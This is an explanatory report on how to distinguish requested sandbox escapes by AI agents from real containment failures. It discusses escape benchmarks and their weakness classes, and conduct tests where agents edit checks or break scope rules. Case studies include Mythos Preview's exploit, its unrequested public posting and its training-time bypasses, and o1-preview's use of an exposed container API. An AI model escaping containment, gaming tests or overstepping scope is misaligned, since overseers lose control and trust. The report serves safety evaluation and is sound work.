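# Telling Deliberate Containment Tests of AI Agents Apart from Real Containment Failures

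## What is a containment test, and what is a containment failure?

In AI agent testing, containment is the set of technical limits that keep an agent inside its test environment. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can work on a task over many steps instead of giving a single answer. Companies and government institutes test how well agents can attack computer systems, usually before a model's release, to help decide what safeguards the model needs. For these tests, they put weaknesses in the environment for the agent to find and exploit, and they set limits around the environment that they do not want the agent to get past.

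In a containment test, testers build an enclosure with a weakness that an agent might exploit, put the agent inside and see whether it gets out. A containment failure occurs when an enclosure that should have kept an agent in does not. The two can look identical to an observer because both can end with an agent outside its enclosure. In 2026, the public heard several quite different events described as "escapes".

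### Agents, sandboxes and flags

An agent is harder to contain than a chatbot mostly because of what surrounds the model. Siddik (2026) points out in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the field, that once a model keeps a memory of earlier steps, reads outside material and calls tools, with passwords and network connections close by, its behaviour in a single exchange is no longer the main security question.

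Testers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes software for building sandboxes and describes how it works in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The model runs outside the sandbox. When it requests a command, a control program, also outside, passes the command in, the sandbox executes it, and the model receives the output. AISI distinguishes three kinds of restriction: limits on the tools the agent may use, on its access to the host (the computer on which the sandbox runs), and on its connections to other systems over the network. One of these restrictions can fail while another still works.

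Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how testers give the model a fictional scenario, tell it that secret information, called the flag, is on another machine on the network, and leave it to find a way in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines the flag as arbitrary data whose retrieval proves that the agent has hacked the system protecting it.

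Released models usually have cyber safeguards, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. Testers often switch these off, because when a model fails a hacking task with the filters on, they cannot tell from the score whether it lacked the skill or a filter stopped it. OpenAI (2026) runs such tests without its usual filters to estimate a model's maximum ability. Safety then depends heavily on the sandbox, and Anthropic acknowledges that testing without the safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Switching off the filters does not remove a model's safety training, though Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack it. Whether the tested model has this training affects what the test shows about its conduct.

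Testers want realistic targets for much the same reason that they want the filters off. Success on an obviously artificial puzzle is poor evidence of what a model could do to a company's network. Test builders therefore give their fictional companies realistic details, and AISI has even given agents access to the open internet, reasoning that a capable human attacker would have it. But when everything in a test looks real, a target that actually is real does not stand out to the agent, as Anthropic notes about its own tests.

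### Four facts about a boundary

Anyone who wants to classify an event needs to establish four facts about the boundary that the agent crossed:

1. Did the operators mean the boundary to stop the agent?
2. Was the boundary in place and working?
3. What had the operators told the agent about it?
4. Did the task permit the agent to cross it?

Intention and permission can differ. An operator may fully intend a firewall (a filter on network traffic) to hold and still write a task that invites the agent to use any route it can find. A boundary is "working", in the sense used here, if it does what its operators set it up to do, even if it has an undiscovered flaw. For example, a lock was working if a burglar had to pick it, but not if nobody had locked it.

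This report uses four terms. A planted weakness is a flaw that the designers put into a test for the agent to find and use. It may be in a target, such as a practice server, or in a wall of the sandbox. A sandbox escape occurs when an agent defeats a working boundary, whether the designers meant that boundary to be beaten or to hold. A containment failure is any event in which a boundary meant to hold did not, because the agent defeated it, someone misconfigured it, or it was missing. An out-of-scope action is one that the test did not permit, whether or not a technical boundary failed.

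The terms overlap on purpose. A single event can be an escape, a containment failure and an out-of-scope action, but an escape can also be something the operators asked for. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) built a test that calls for an escape. They tell the agent that it is inside a container, a walled-off portion of a computer's operating system, and that its goal is to get out. The agent succeeds if it reads a file outside the container. A second enclosure surrounds the container and is meant to keep the agent in. An agent that reads the file but stays within the second enclosure has escaped a sandbox without causing a containment failure.

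A test's scope is the set of targets and actions that its rules permit, but there may be nothing to enforce those rules. CoSAI (2026), a coalition concerned with the security of AI systems, describes an example from outside testing, in which a consumer's AI agent cancelled a stranger's reservation while trying to book a gym class. The agent had legitimate access to the gym's booking interface, which did not check whose reservation it was cancelling. CoSAI argues that no sandbox would have stopped this, because a sandbox limits which systems an agent can reach but not what it can do in them.

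Public accounts rarely keep these things apart, and the word "escape" does duty for all of them:

- AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* uses it for agents that beat a planted weakness on request.
- LawAI (2026), the Institute for Law & AI, uses it for agents at OpenAI that broke through a boundary meant to hold.
- The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote that Anthropic's models had "similarly escaped", although, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, explains a few paragraphs after writing that they "broke out", a misconfiguration had left the internet open to them.
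- CoSAI applies it to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that fetched test answers from the code-hosting site GitHub. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, the test's own list of permitted addresses had left that site reachable.

The label "containment failure" is not much more reliable. LawAI applies it to an event at AISI, but AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that no model escaped its sandbox.

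### One observation, six explanations

An invented test network shows why the four facts matter. A practice server holds the flag behind a weak password that the designers planted. A software server fetches programs from public collections on the internet and passes them to the agent, so the agent can install what it needs without contacting the internet itself. An outer firewall blocks every other connection to the outside. This is a sensible design, and OpenAI used a real counterpart in its research environment, combining an internal package server with controls on outgoing traffic.

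Suppose the agent guesses the weak password and reads the flag. The planted weakness has served its purpose, and there is nothing else to classify, because the practice server was a target, not part of the wall (the firewall and the software server together). Now suppose the log also shows that the agent reached the internet. The table gives six ways this could have happened.

| How the agent got there | Did the operators mean the wall to stop it? | Was the wall in place and working? | What had the operators told the agent? | Did the task permit the crossing? | Classification |
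|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It exploited an unknown flaw in the software server | Yes | Yes | "Stay inside the network" | No | Sandbox escape, containment failure and out-of-scope action |
| It exploited the same unknown flaw | Yes | Yes | "Use any route you can find" | Yes | Sandbox escape and containment failure |
| It opened a web page, because a technician had left the firewall off | Yes | No | "Stay inside the network" | No | Containment failure and out-of-scope action |
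| It opened a web page, because a technician had left the firewall off | Yes | No | "You have no internet access" | No, but only the operators' own notes contain the rule | Containment failure, and an out-of-scope action without warning |
| It opened a web page, because the operators had opened the firewall to web traffic | No | Open on purpose | "Download any tools you need" | Yes | None of these |
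| It exploited a flaw that the designers had planted in the firewall, and reached a web page of theirs | No | Yes | "Get out and read our page" | Yes | Sandbox escape |

Permission alone matters less than one might expect. If the operators loosen the instructions, an agent that exploits a flaw they didn't know about no longer breaks any rule, but containment has still failed and the operators have the same flaw to fix.

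An agent has escaped only if it got past a barrier that was working. If the firewall was off, the agent didn't defeat it. A useful check is whether an ordinary request from any program would have gone through. If so, the agent did not escape, even if the consequences were alarming.

Some cases fall between the two. Suppose the firewall was on but still had its factory password, and the agent logged in and changed the settings. Ordinary requests failed until the agent acted, so this was an escape, even though the operators' carelessness made it easy. Similarly, several of Marchand and colleagues' tasks consist of badly configured containers, and they count an agent as having escaped if it exploits the bad setting to read the outside file.

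What the operators told the agent affects how far anyone can blame it for crossing the boundary, but not whether the boundary held. "You have no internet access" is a description, while "stay inside the network" is an instruction. An agent that has only the description and finds that a web page loads could conclude either that the description was wrong or that the page is a simulated part of the exercise, and nothing in its instructions settles which. An agent with the instruction should stop in either case. This distinction matters in practice because Anthropic reports that its own prompts in 2026 stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag.

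If the operators opened the firewall on purpose, the agent reaching the internet is not an incident, but it can lead to one. Suppose the rules allow attacks only on the practice server, and the agent downloads its tools and then starts guessing passwords on a stranger's website. That action is out of scope, and possibly serious, even though every technical boundary worked as the operators intended.

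### What each kind of event is evidence of

A sandbox escape is equally good evidence of a model's ability whether or not the testers asked for it. How much ability it shows depends on the barrier. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw takes considerable skill, using a default password does not, and loading a web page while the firewall is off shows no skill in breaking out, though what the agent does once outside may show plenty of skill. Ability is also separate from intent, since an agent that escapes because that was its task has followed an instruction. Siddik defines a "cyber-capable" model purely by the tasks it can perform, with no claim about what it is inclined to do, and Marchand and colleagues likewise treat the risk as depending on motivation as well as capability.

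Out-of-scope actions reflect on the model's conduct only to the extent that the agent had reason to know better. Anthropic says that the line between an aligned action and a harmful one depends on the model's understanding of its situation. An agent that recognises a limit and carries on is more worrying than one that attacks a real company while mistakenly believing it is part of the test. In the OpenAI case, METR found that agents joined an attack they recognised as out of scope for their tasks. Such evidence still counts when the filters were off, provided that the model still had its safety training, because the filters would have blocked the behaviour but don't determine whether a model attempts it.

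A containment failure is evidence about the operator's security. Siddik's main conclusion from the 2026 incidents is that the test environment is part of the security boundary, and that a model's good score on a hacking test is no evidence that the environment would have contained that model. If containment was missing, the failure may reveal almost nothing about the model. If the agent broke through sound containment, the failure reveals something about both the model and the operator's security. Anthropic judged its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software and settings around the model, though it granted that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. This judgement is plausible on the facts Anthropic gives, but it is also the more comfortable one for a company that sells the model, which is a reason to want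 the four facts as well as the label.

The label matters because different kinds of incident need different repairs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, comparing the events at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, warned that conflating them "will lead to the wrong remediation". An unknown flaw in the software server calls for a patch and a second, independent barrier. If a technician left the firewall off, the operators need to test every route to the internet before the next run. If an agent attacked a stranger's website over a connection the operators had opened for it, they need clear rules and monitoring that can stop a run in progress, and the model's developer may need to change its training.

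## How do tests with planted weaknesses work?

A test with a planted weakness needs a barrier that the agent can get past, a second barrier behind it that should hold, and a way to prove that the agent got past the first. SandboxEscapeBench, the container test mentioned earlier, has all three. Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and AISI released it in March 2026 and later updated it because a newer model had beaten every scenario.

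### Inside SandboxEscapeBench

The container runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the flag is in a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. The designers planted a weakness in the container that they knew how to exploit, but left none that they knew of in the virtual machine.

The agent starts with a command line inside the container, usually with administrator rights there. It can reach the internet but has no search tool. The testers tell it its goal, that it is helping an ethical security company, and that it may do "anything necessary to complete the challenge". They don't tell it which weakness to look for. Nobody plays the defender, so the agent doesn't need to avoid detection.

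The 18 scenarios cover three layers of container software:

- Four concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. In one of them, for example, an account has more permissions than it needs.
- Eight concern the runtime, the software that starts and runs each container. In six of these, the container has too much access to the machine around it, and the other two contain known bugs.
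- Six concern the kernel, the core of the operating system, which a container shares with its host. Five of these contain known bugs, and in the sixth a bad setting exposes the host's running programs.

Across the layers, eight scenarios use bad settings and ten use bugs from the public catalogue of security flaws. One expert rated the difficulty of each scenario from 1 to 5. Two others rated them without seeing the first expert's ratings, and most disagreements were by one point. The six easiest scenarios all use bad settings, which a professional could exploit in half an hour or less. The five hardest all use published bugs.

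To succeed, the agent must submit the exact text of the flag, because its own claim of success may be false. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that the team checked and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run. The team also gave models a working solution to each scenario to confirm that the flag was reachable and that the scoring worked.

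### How often the agents got out

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five attempts at each scenario. They later added stronger ones, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The table gives the success rates for five of the models.

| Difficulty (scenarios) | Estimated time for a professional | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview |
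|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3) | Under 10 minutes | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 (3) | 10–30 minutes | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 (7) | 30 minutes–2 hours | 0% | 41% | 41% | 71% | 86% |
| 4 (2) | 30–60 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (3) | 1–2 hours | 0% | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |
| All (18) | | 18% | 49% | 52% | 68% | 84% |

The table makes the two newest models look somewhat better by comparison than they should, because they could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per attempt, while the others could use only 2.5 million. Success rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tokens was multiplied by a given factor. In the original tests, many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a great many of them.

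Mythos Preview's 84% probably understates its ability. It beat every scenario at least once, and in all 14 of its failed attempts the sandbox had stopped responding, generally because the agent's exploit had crashed it. The team counted crashes as failures, reasoning that a crash in a real system would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. The dip at level 4 is less surprising given that the level has only two scenarios and the difficulty ratings reflect what is hard for people.

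A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, well below the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 scenarios at the outset, and it stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of the failed runs they checked. Some of those failures may therefore reflect unwillingness rather than inability.

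### Routes that nobody planned

The flag shows that the agent got out, but not how. While building the test, the team found that agents had reached the flag by four unintended routes. In two cases, the agent logged in to the virtual machine over the network with default credentials that the designers had left in place. In the other two, it used a different kernel bug from the planted one. It is easy to leave extra bugs in by mistake, because the simplest way to plant an old kernel bug is to install an old kernel, which has other old bugs too.

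All four routes led to the virtual machine, where the flag was, and the agents had permission to use any means. The routes were a problem for the measurement because guessing a default password doesn't show that a model can exploit a kernel bug. The team closed the routes by disabling password logins, replacing the default key, and removing a kernel feature and one of the container's permissions. They also read the transcripts of successful escapes to look for other shortcuts.

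*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such routes. If the target is carefully checked software and the test runs on an ordinary Linux system, escaping the test may be easier than finding the flaw in the target.

### Planted secrets and network filters

Testers can also deliberately weaken things other than containers. *SandboxBench*, part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that run on AISI's software, has 15 challenges. In eight, the agent tries to get out of a container. In three, it tries to send a secret out through a network filter, and in four, it looks for passwords and keys that the designers have hidden in places such as settings files. The container challenges require stronger proof than SandboxEscapeBench does, because the agent must write a file on the host rather than just read one.

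The eighth container challenge has no planted weakness. The container has its default settings, and the agent can escape only by finding a new weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, failed it, though it passed five of the other seven with hints. The challenge is a useful control, but one older model's failure is weak evidence that default containers are safe.

Some of the other failures provide no information about the model. Gemini failed to find one set of planted secrets because the test environment lacked the service that should have held them. Inspect Evals therefore warns that a result of "contained" may mean only that the agent made no successful attempt.

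### What a successful escape shows

An agent that escapes in one of these tests has shown that it can exploit that class of weakness when asked. A real sandbox would fail in the same way only if it had such a weakness, the agent tried to exploit it, and the attempt succeeded. SandboxEscapeBench plants the weakness and asks the agent to escape, so it measures only whether the attempt succeeds.

As an invented example, suppose that 1 sandbox in 20 has a usable weakness, that an agent in such a sandbox tries to escape in 1 run out of 100, and that 84% of those attempts succeed. The chance of an escape in any one run is then 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.84, or about 1 in 2,400. That is far below the 84% success rate, but a company with a million runs should still expect about 420 escapes.

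The first number depends on the sandbox. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) points out that SandboxEscapeBench does not measure how many weaknesses a sandbox has or how easily an agent can reach them. As of June 2026, it covered only ordinary containers, not stronger designs such as containers that each run in their own small virtual machine. Other research cannot easily fill the gap. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared test. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading their results as the likelihood of a break-in to a defended system.

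Planted flaws may be easier to exploit than real ones because the agent knows there is a flaw to find, while someone attacking a real sandbox does not. The bugs are also public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. In one of the unplanned escapes, the agent recalled both that a default key existed and where to find it on the web.

Marchand and colleagues reply that unknown flaws are an "open-ended, shifting target", whereas a fixed set of known flaws gives a controlled measure of ability. AISI adds that the bad settings are common in the real world and easily arise in developers' tools and hastily built test environments. It also keeps a private set of scenarios for its own use.

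This is a good defence of using the test to compare models, especially on the scenarios with bad settings, but it does not show that a high score predicts success against unknown flaws. An experiment with hints suggests that the test measures some skill at finding weaknesses as well as exploiting them. When the team told agents which weakness was present, both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded much sooner, so part of the difficulty had been finding it. With larger budgets, the hints still roughly doubled Opus's success on hard scenarios but hardly changed GPT-5's.

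Other evidence has since made the objection less reassuring. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview by having it search for unknown flaws and build exploits for them, because no public test of exploitation was hard enough. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) notes that agents have found new bugs in virtual machines, which SandboxEscapeBench relies on for containment, though the paper assumes that defenders will patch them. Planted flaws may well be easier than real ones, but that doesn't mean agents can't exploit real ones.

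### Would the agent try it unasked?

SandboxEscapeBench tests ability. A test of conduct asks the agent to do something else while leaving a forbidden route within reach, and records whether the agent takes it. Researchers usually call these two properties capability and propensity. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes them as what models can do and "what they tend to choose". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that propensity depends on the conditions in which the agent works, so an evaluation of it can become outdated when those conditions change.

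An agent's conduct is hard to score because someone usually has to decide whether it cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by setting tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. It takes ordinary programming tasks, each with a written specification and automatic checks, and changes the checks to contradict the specification. If the correct answer to some input is 2, for example, a changed check might require 3. In a harsher version, one check requires 2 and another requires 3 for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification over the checks and forbid it to alter the checks, so any pass means it broke a rule.

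Some agents passed anyway by editing the checks. Others wrote programs that recognised the test input and returned the wrong answer for it, or that counted their calls and answered differently the second time. GPT-5 passed 76% of the larger software tasks in which one check had been changed, but only 2.9% of the smaller puzzles.

The test has had faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the changes had broken the test files in 54 of 348 software tasks with one altered check and in 66 of 348 with contradictory checks. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the correct solution failed every changed test, but a broken file would also make it fail. An agent is unlikely to pass a broken test without rewriting it, so these tasks probably made the published cheating rates too low.

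The instructions matter more. On the puzzles with contradictory checks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest instructions and 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and report any flawed check. Newer models are just as sensitive:

- Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible puzzles, or 22%. The stronger Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 3% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 only 2%. On a set of 60 puzzles, adding the sentence "This session is recorded." cut Sonnet's passes from 22 to 6, and an instruction not to tailor the program to the checks cut them to 1.
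- Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small tasks on the same principle. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when they asked it about hypothetical dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

Sonnet 5.5 therefore has a cheating rate of 22% in one study and zero in the other. Such a rate depends on the tasks and instructions as well as the model, so quoting it as a fixed trait of the model would be a mistake.

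It is also unclear whether all of this is cheating. Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification, but also that the work would be accepted when all the checks passed, and an agent could not both follow the specification and pass every check. When they added a sentence giving the specification priority, the cheating stopped in all 280 runs, across seven models. Perhaps the models had only been guessing what the user wanted most. But the three models that cheated in the main experiment had recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time, and clearly told the user about it only 27% of the time. An agent that is honestly unsure should mention the problem, so silence about a known conflict is stronger evidence of bad conduct than passing the checks.

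*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the containment problem. It consists of 30 hacking tasks in which the flag lies behind a boundary. The researchers ran each task without a rule against crossing the boundary, to measure the agent's ability, and with the rule, to measure its conduct. In one task, the agent must retrieve a code from a restricted help-desk ticket, and the only way to read the ticket is to reassign it, which the rule forbids.

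Under the rule, a captured flag proves a violation, but an agent that captured no flag may still have broken the rule and found nothing. The team therefore had another AI model judge the remaining transcripts. Flags alone revealed 227 violations, and the AI judge reported 331 more. In 46 of those, the agent had obtained the flag but never submitted it. The judge was somewhat too strict. An expert agreed with only 36 of 50 sampled violations, but found none that the judge had missed.

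The eight models broke the rule in 13% to 66% of runs, and the more capable ones did not consistently break it more often. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81% of the tasks when the rule was absent and broke it in 30% of runs when it was present, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71% and broke it in 66%. The tasks offer no permitted way to reach the goal, so Caldwell and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for work where one exists.

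These conduct tests show that some models break stated rules when the rules block the goal, which is a reason to worry about sandboxes. None of the tests measures how often an agent would try to break out of a container unasked.

A test of ability can also become an unplanned test of conduct when the agent cheats. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found the model exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions during ordinary software tasks. METR was trying to estimate the length of task the model could complete, measured in human working time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of the figures reliable.

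## Can an escape that was asked for also be a containment failure?

Yes, because the operators may have been relying on the containment to hold even though an instruction gave the agent permission to escape. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, which describes the model's abilities and conduct.

### The Mythos Preview episode

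The episode took place in an automated audit of the model's behaviour. In these audits, an investigator model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model being tested, and a separate judge model scores the result. Anthropic runs about 2,300 of these sessions per model, using about 1,150 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. Mythos Preview was the first model for which the investigator could also provide real tools, running on "isolated sandbox computers", so the sandbox in this episode was real even though the user was simulated.

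A simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from its sandbox and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model developed what Anthropic calls a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit" and used it to get broad internet access from a system that was meant to reach only a few predetermined services. It then emailed the researcher, who wasn't expecting the message. Without being asked, it also posted details of its exploit on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public.

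Anthropic adds that the episode "does not demonstrate the model fully escaping containment". The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, were on a separate and better protected system, and the model did not show that it could reach them or any of Anthropic's internal services. This is a fair point about how bad the episode was, but Anthropic is using "containment" to mean everything that stands between the model and independent operation. Under the definition given earlier, a containment failure occurs if even one boundary that was meant to hold fails.

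### Three acts, three answers

The episode is easier to classify in parts, so the table applies the four facts to the requested escape, the wider access and the posting. The email has no separate column because the user asked for that email.

| | Escaping the sandbox | Gaining broad internet access | Posting details of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic mean a boundary to stop it? | Probably | Yes | Only indirectly, by keeping the agent off the open internet |
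| Was the boundary in place and working? | Apparently | Yes, since getting past it took an exploit | The agent had already defeated it |
| What had the agent been told? | To try to escape | To find a way to message the researcher | Nothing that Anthropic has published |
| Did the task permit it? | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Classification | Sandbox escape, and probably a containment failure | Sandbox escape and containment failure | Out-of-scope action |

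The internet access is the clearest containment failure because it is the only part for which Anthropic states the intended limit. Readers have to infer what Anthropic intended for the sandbox as a whole. Anthropic calls it "secured" and regards the escape as showing a potentially dangerous ability to get around its safeguards, which suggests that the sandbox was meant to prevent escapes. The audit's purpose suggests the same. Unlike SandboxEscapeBench, the audit was a broad test of conduct, and the sandbox was there to make it safe to run. The investigator was therefore asking for an escape from a safety measure. Anthropic doesn't mention a planted weakness or a second enclosure around the sandbox.

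The strongest evidence that the limit was meant to hold comes from the model's training, where nobody had asked for an escape. Anthropic found that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut on its task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic calls the behaviour "highly concerning" and says the technique matched the one in the requested escape, so the audit had exposed a method that also worked against restrictions in training.

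Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report, cites both episodes when it acknowledges that the company's sandboxes "may sometimes be misconfigured" in ways that a model as capable as Mythos Preview could exploit. Outside testers found that an early version of the model was very good at escaping through known flaws and bad settings, but the model found no new exploit in a properly configured and fully updated sandbox. So it is quite possible that the audit's sandbox had an ordinary weakness. In that case the escape would demonstrate less skill, but it would still be an escape, because an ordinary request to the open internet would have failed.

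Several things remain unclear:

- **Whether there were one or two barriers.** In one passage, Anthropic describes the escape first and the wider internet access as a further step. In another, it describes the requested escape itself as a bypass of network restrictions. If these were the same event, the act that the user asked for was itself the containment failure.
- **Whether the task permitted broad internet access.** Anthropic lists the access among "additional, more concerning actions", but the agent needed some route to the outside to send a message. If one of the few permitted services could have carried it, broad access went beyond the task. If none could, the request more or less implied it.
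- **Who decided to ask.** Anthropic writes that "we had an investigator model explicitly ask" for the bypass, which suggests that staff planned the request. But the investigator has a lot of freedom within a scenario, and the email surprised the researcher.
- **Whether any instruction forbade the posting.** Anthropic groups the episode with other "reckless" actions, a word it uses both for ignoring explicit limits and for ignoring common sense.

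The last point affects how badly the posting reflects on the model, but the posting was out of scope either way, because a request to tell one researcher about an escape doesn't justify publishing the method.

The acts also need different fixes. After early internal use of the model, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise, among other things, "unwarranted scope expansion", which reasonably describes the posting. Anthropic also increasingly uses Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes.

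Anthropic has since built a test that measures whether a model reaches outside its sandbox separately from what it does there. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful left outside. Nobody asks the models to escape. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones, an improvement that a single "escape rate" would have hidden.

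### How others told the story

Most retellings included the sandwich but were less careful to mention the instruction to escape and the unrequested posting. Leaving out either one makes the episode look very different.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026), published the day after the system card, leaves out the instruction to escape. It says Mythos Preview "broke out" of a sandbox, emailed a researcher to announce it and then posted publicly without being asked. A reader would naturally conclude that the model had decided to leave and that the email was a boast, but the user had requested both the escape and the email. The Next Web calls the episode a "containment failure". That label is right because Anthropic's network restrictions failed, whatever the model's motive. The headline also presents the escape as the reason Anthropic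 wouldn't release the model, but Anthropic's stated reason was mainly the model's general skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The same omission appears in policy writing. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, list the escape among "reckless, deceptive, and unauthorized actions" without mentioning that a user had asked for it. Of the three acts, only the posting fits easily in that list. The escape shows what the model could do when asked. Correcting this does not undermine their wider argument that testing before release is not enough and that developers need live monitoring. Better evidence for that argument comes from other cases they cite, in which early versions of the model searched for credentials and gave themselves extra permissions.

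Some of the confusion comes from headlines. Landymore's *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing* reports both the instruction to escape and the unrequested posting, but its headline mentions neither.

Sceptics tend to make the opposite mistake. *The Anthropic scam?* emphasises that Anthropic told the model to get out and report back, and its subtitle reduces the affair to an AI that learned to "Send a Sandwich‑Time Email and Call It a Jailbreak". This usefully corrects the story that the model broke out on its own initiative. But describing only the request, the escape and the email leaves out the one act that nobody wanted, which makes the model seem merely obedient. It also makes it easy to forget that the model, while following instructions, defeated a network restriction that Anthropic was relying on.

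Some accounts describe the same escape as both unauthorised and requested. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model accessed the internet "without authorisation" and that it had been instructed to attempt an escape. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* explains that the model wasn't supposed to have internet access and that a simulated user had told it to break out. Both descriptions can be true because the first concerns what the operators intended and the second concerns what the user permitted.

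The most careful treatment is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026), created on 30 July. Its description includes the instruction, the wider access, the email and the posting. An editor's note then limits the incident to the posting and expressly excludes the "instructed sandbox escape" and the email. This is sensible if the aim is to record what the model did wrong, but the entry does not list the failed network restriction separately. Anyone using the database to count containment failures would find a case of unwanted publication and miss the failed restriction.

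*Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes* argues that readers fixated on the sandwich email and overlooked the unrequested bypasses in training, which may be the more important finding. It estimates from public data that training involved hundreds of millions of episodes, so a success rate of 0.01% would mean tens of thousands of bypasses. The estimate is rough, and a commenter who appears to work at Anthropic objected to an earlier title that had the model "hacking Anthropic", because as far as the company knew, it had not reached Anthropic's own systems. But the commenter agreed that internet access "was meant to be restricted" in those sandboxes, so there was little dispute about whether a boundary had failed.

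### An earlier case with no instruction to escape

An episode from 2024 shows the reverse combination. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published that September, describes a capture-the-flag test of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The tested version lacked the released version's extra safety training. The model was supposed to find and exploit a flaw in software running in a container on the network, but a bug had stopped the container from starting, so the intended route to the flag didn't exist.

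The model couldn't connect, so it scanned the network for a fault. It found that a misconfiguration had left the control interface of the container software open on the virtual machine hosting the test. It used this interface to list the running containers, found the broken one and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the container with a command that printed the flag, and read the flag from the logs.

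OpenAI interpreted the episode in two ways. It called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from a model. It also saw elements of power seeking, because the model had found its goal impossible, gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. Both readings are defensible. An engineer might well do the same with a broken server, but it would be worrying if a much more capable model did it somewhere more important. ZME Science wrote that o1 had "hacked its own challenge" and bypassed a legitimate but more difficult route, although that route was closed because the target was down. The behaviour was not consistent across the o1 family, since OpenAI had not seen it in its hacking tests when it reported on the full o1 model that December.

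No one had told o1-preview to leave the practice target, and OpenAI had not intended the control interface to be reachable. But the interface answered ordinary requests, so the model did not defeat a working barrier. OpenAI also states that its security did not rely on the isolation between the container and the host, or on the virtual machine. If so, no boundary that OpenAI relied on had failed. The failure was in the measurement, as with the unplanned routes through SandboxEscapeBench. This conclusion depends on a statement OpenAI made after the event, and a company can easily claim that it never relied on a boundary that an agent has already crossed.

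Mythos Preview did what it was asked and still caused a containment failure, while o1-preview apparently didn't cause one even though nobody had asked for the route it took. Because Mythos Preview was told to escape, its escape isn't good evidence that it wanted to get out. But the request didn't cover the posting, so it doesn't excuse it. Nor does the request show whether the containment was supposed to hold. Only the operators know that, and Anthropic could have settled most of the uncertainty by stating which limits the test allowed the model to defeat.

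## What happened when agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment?

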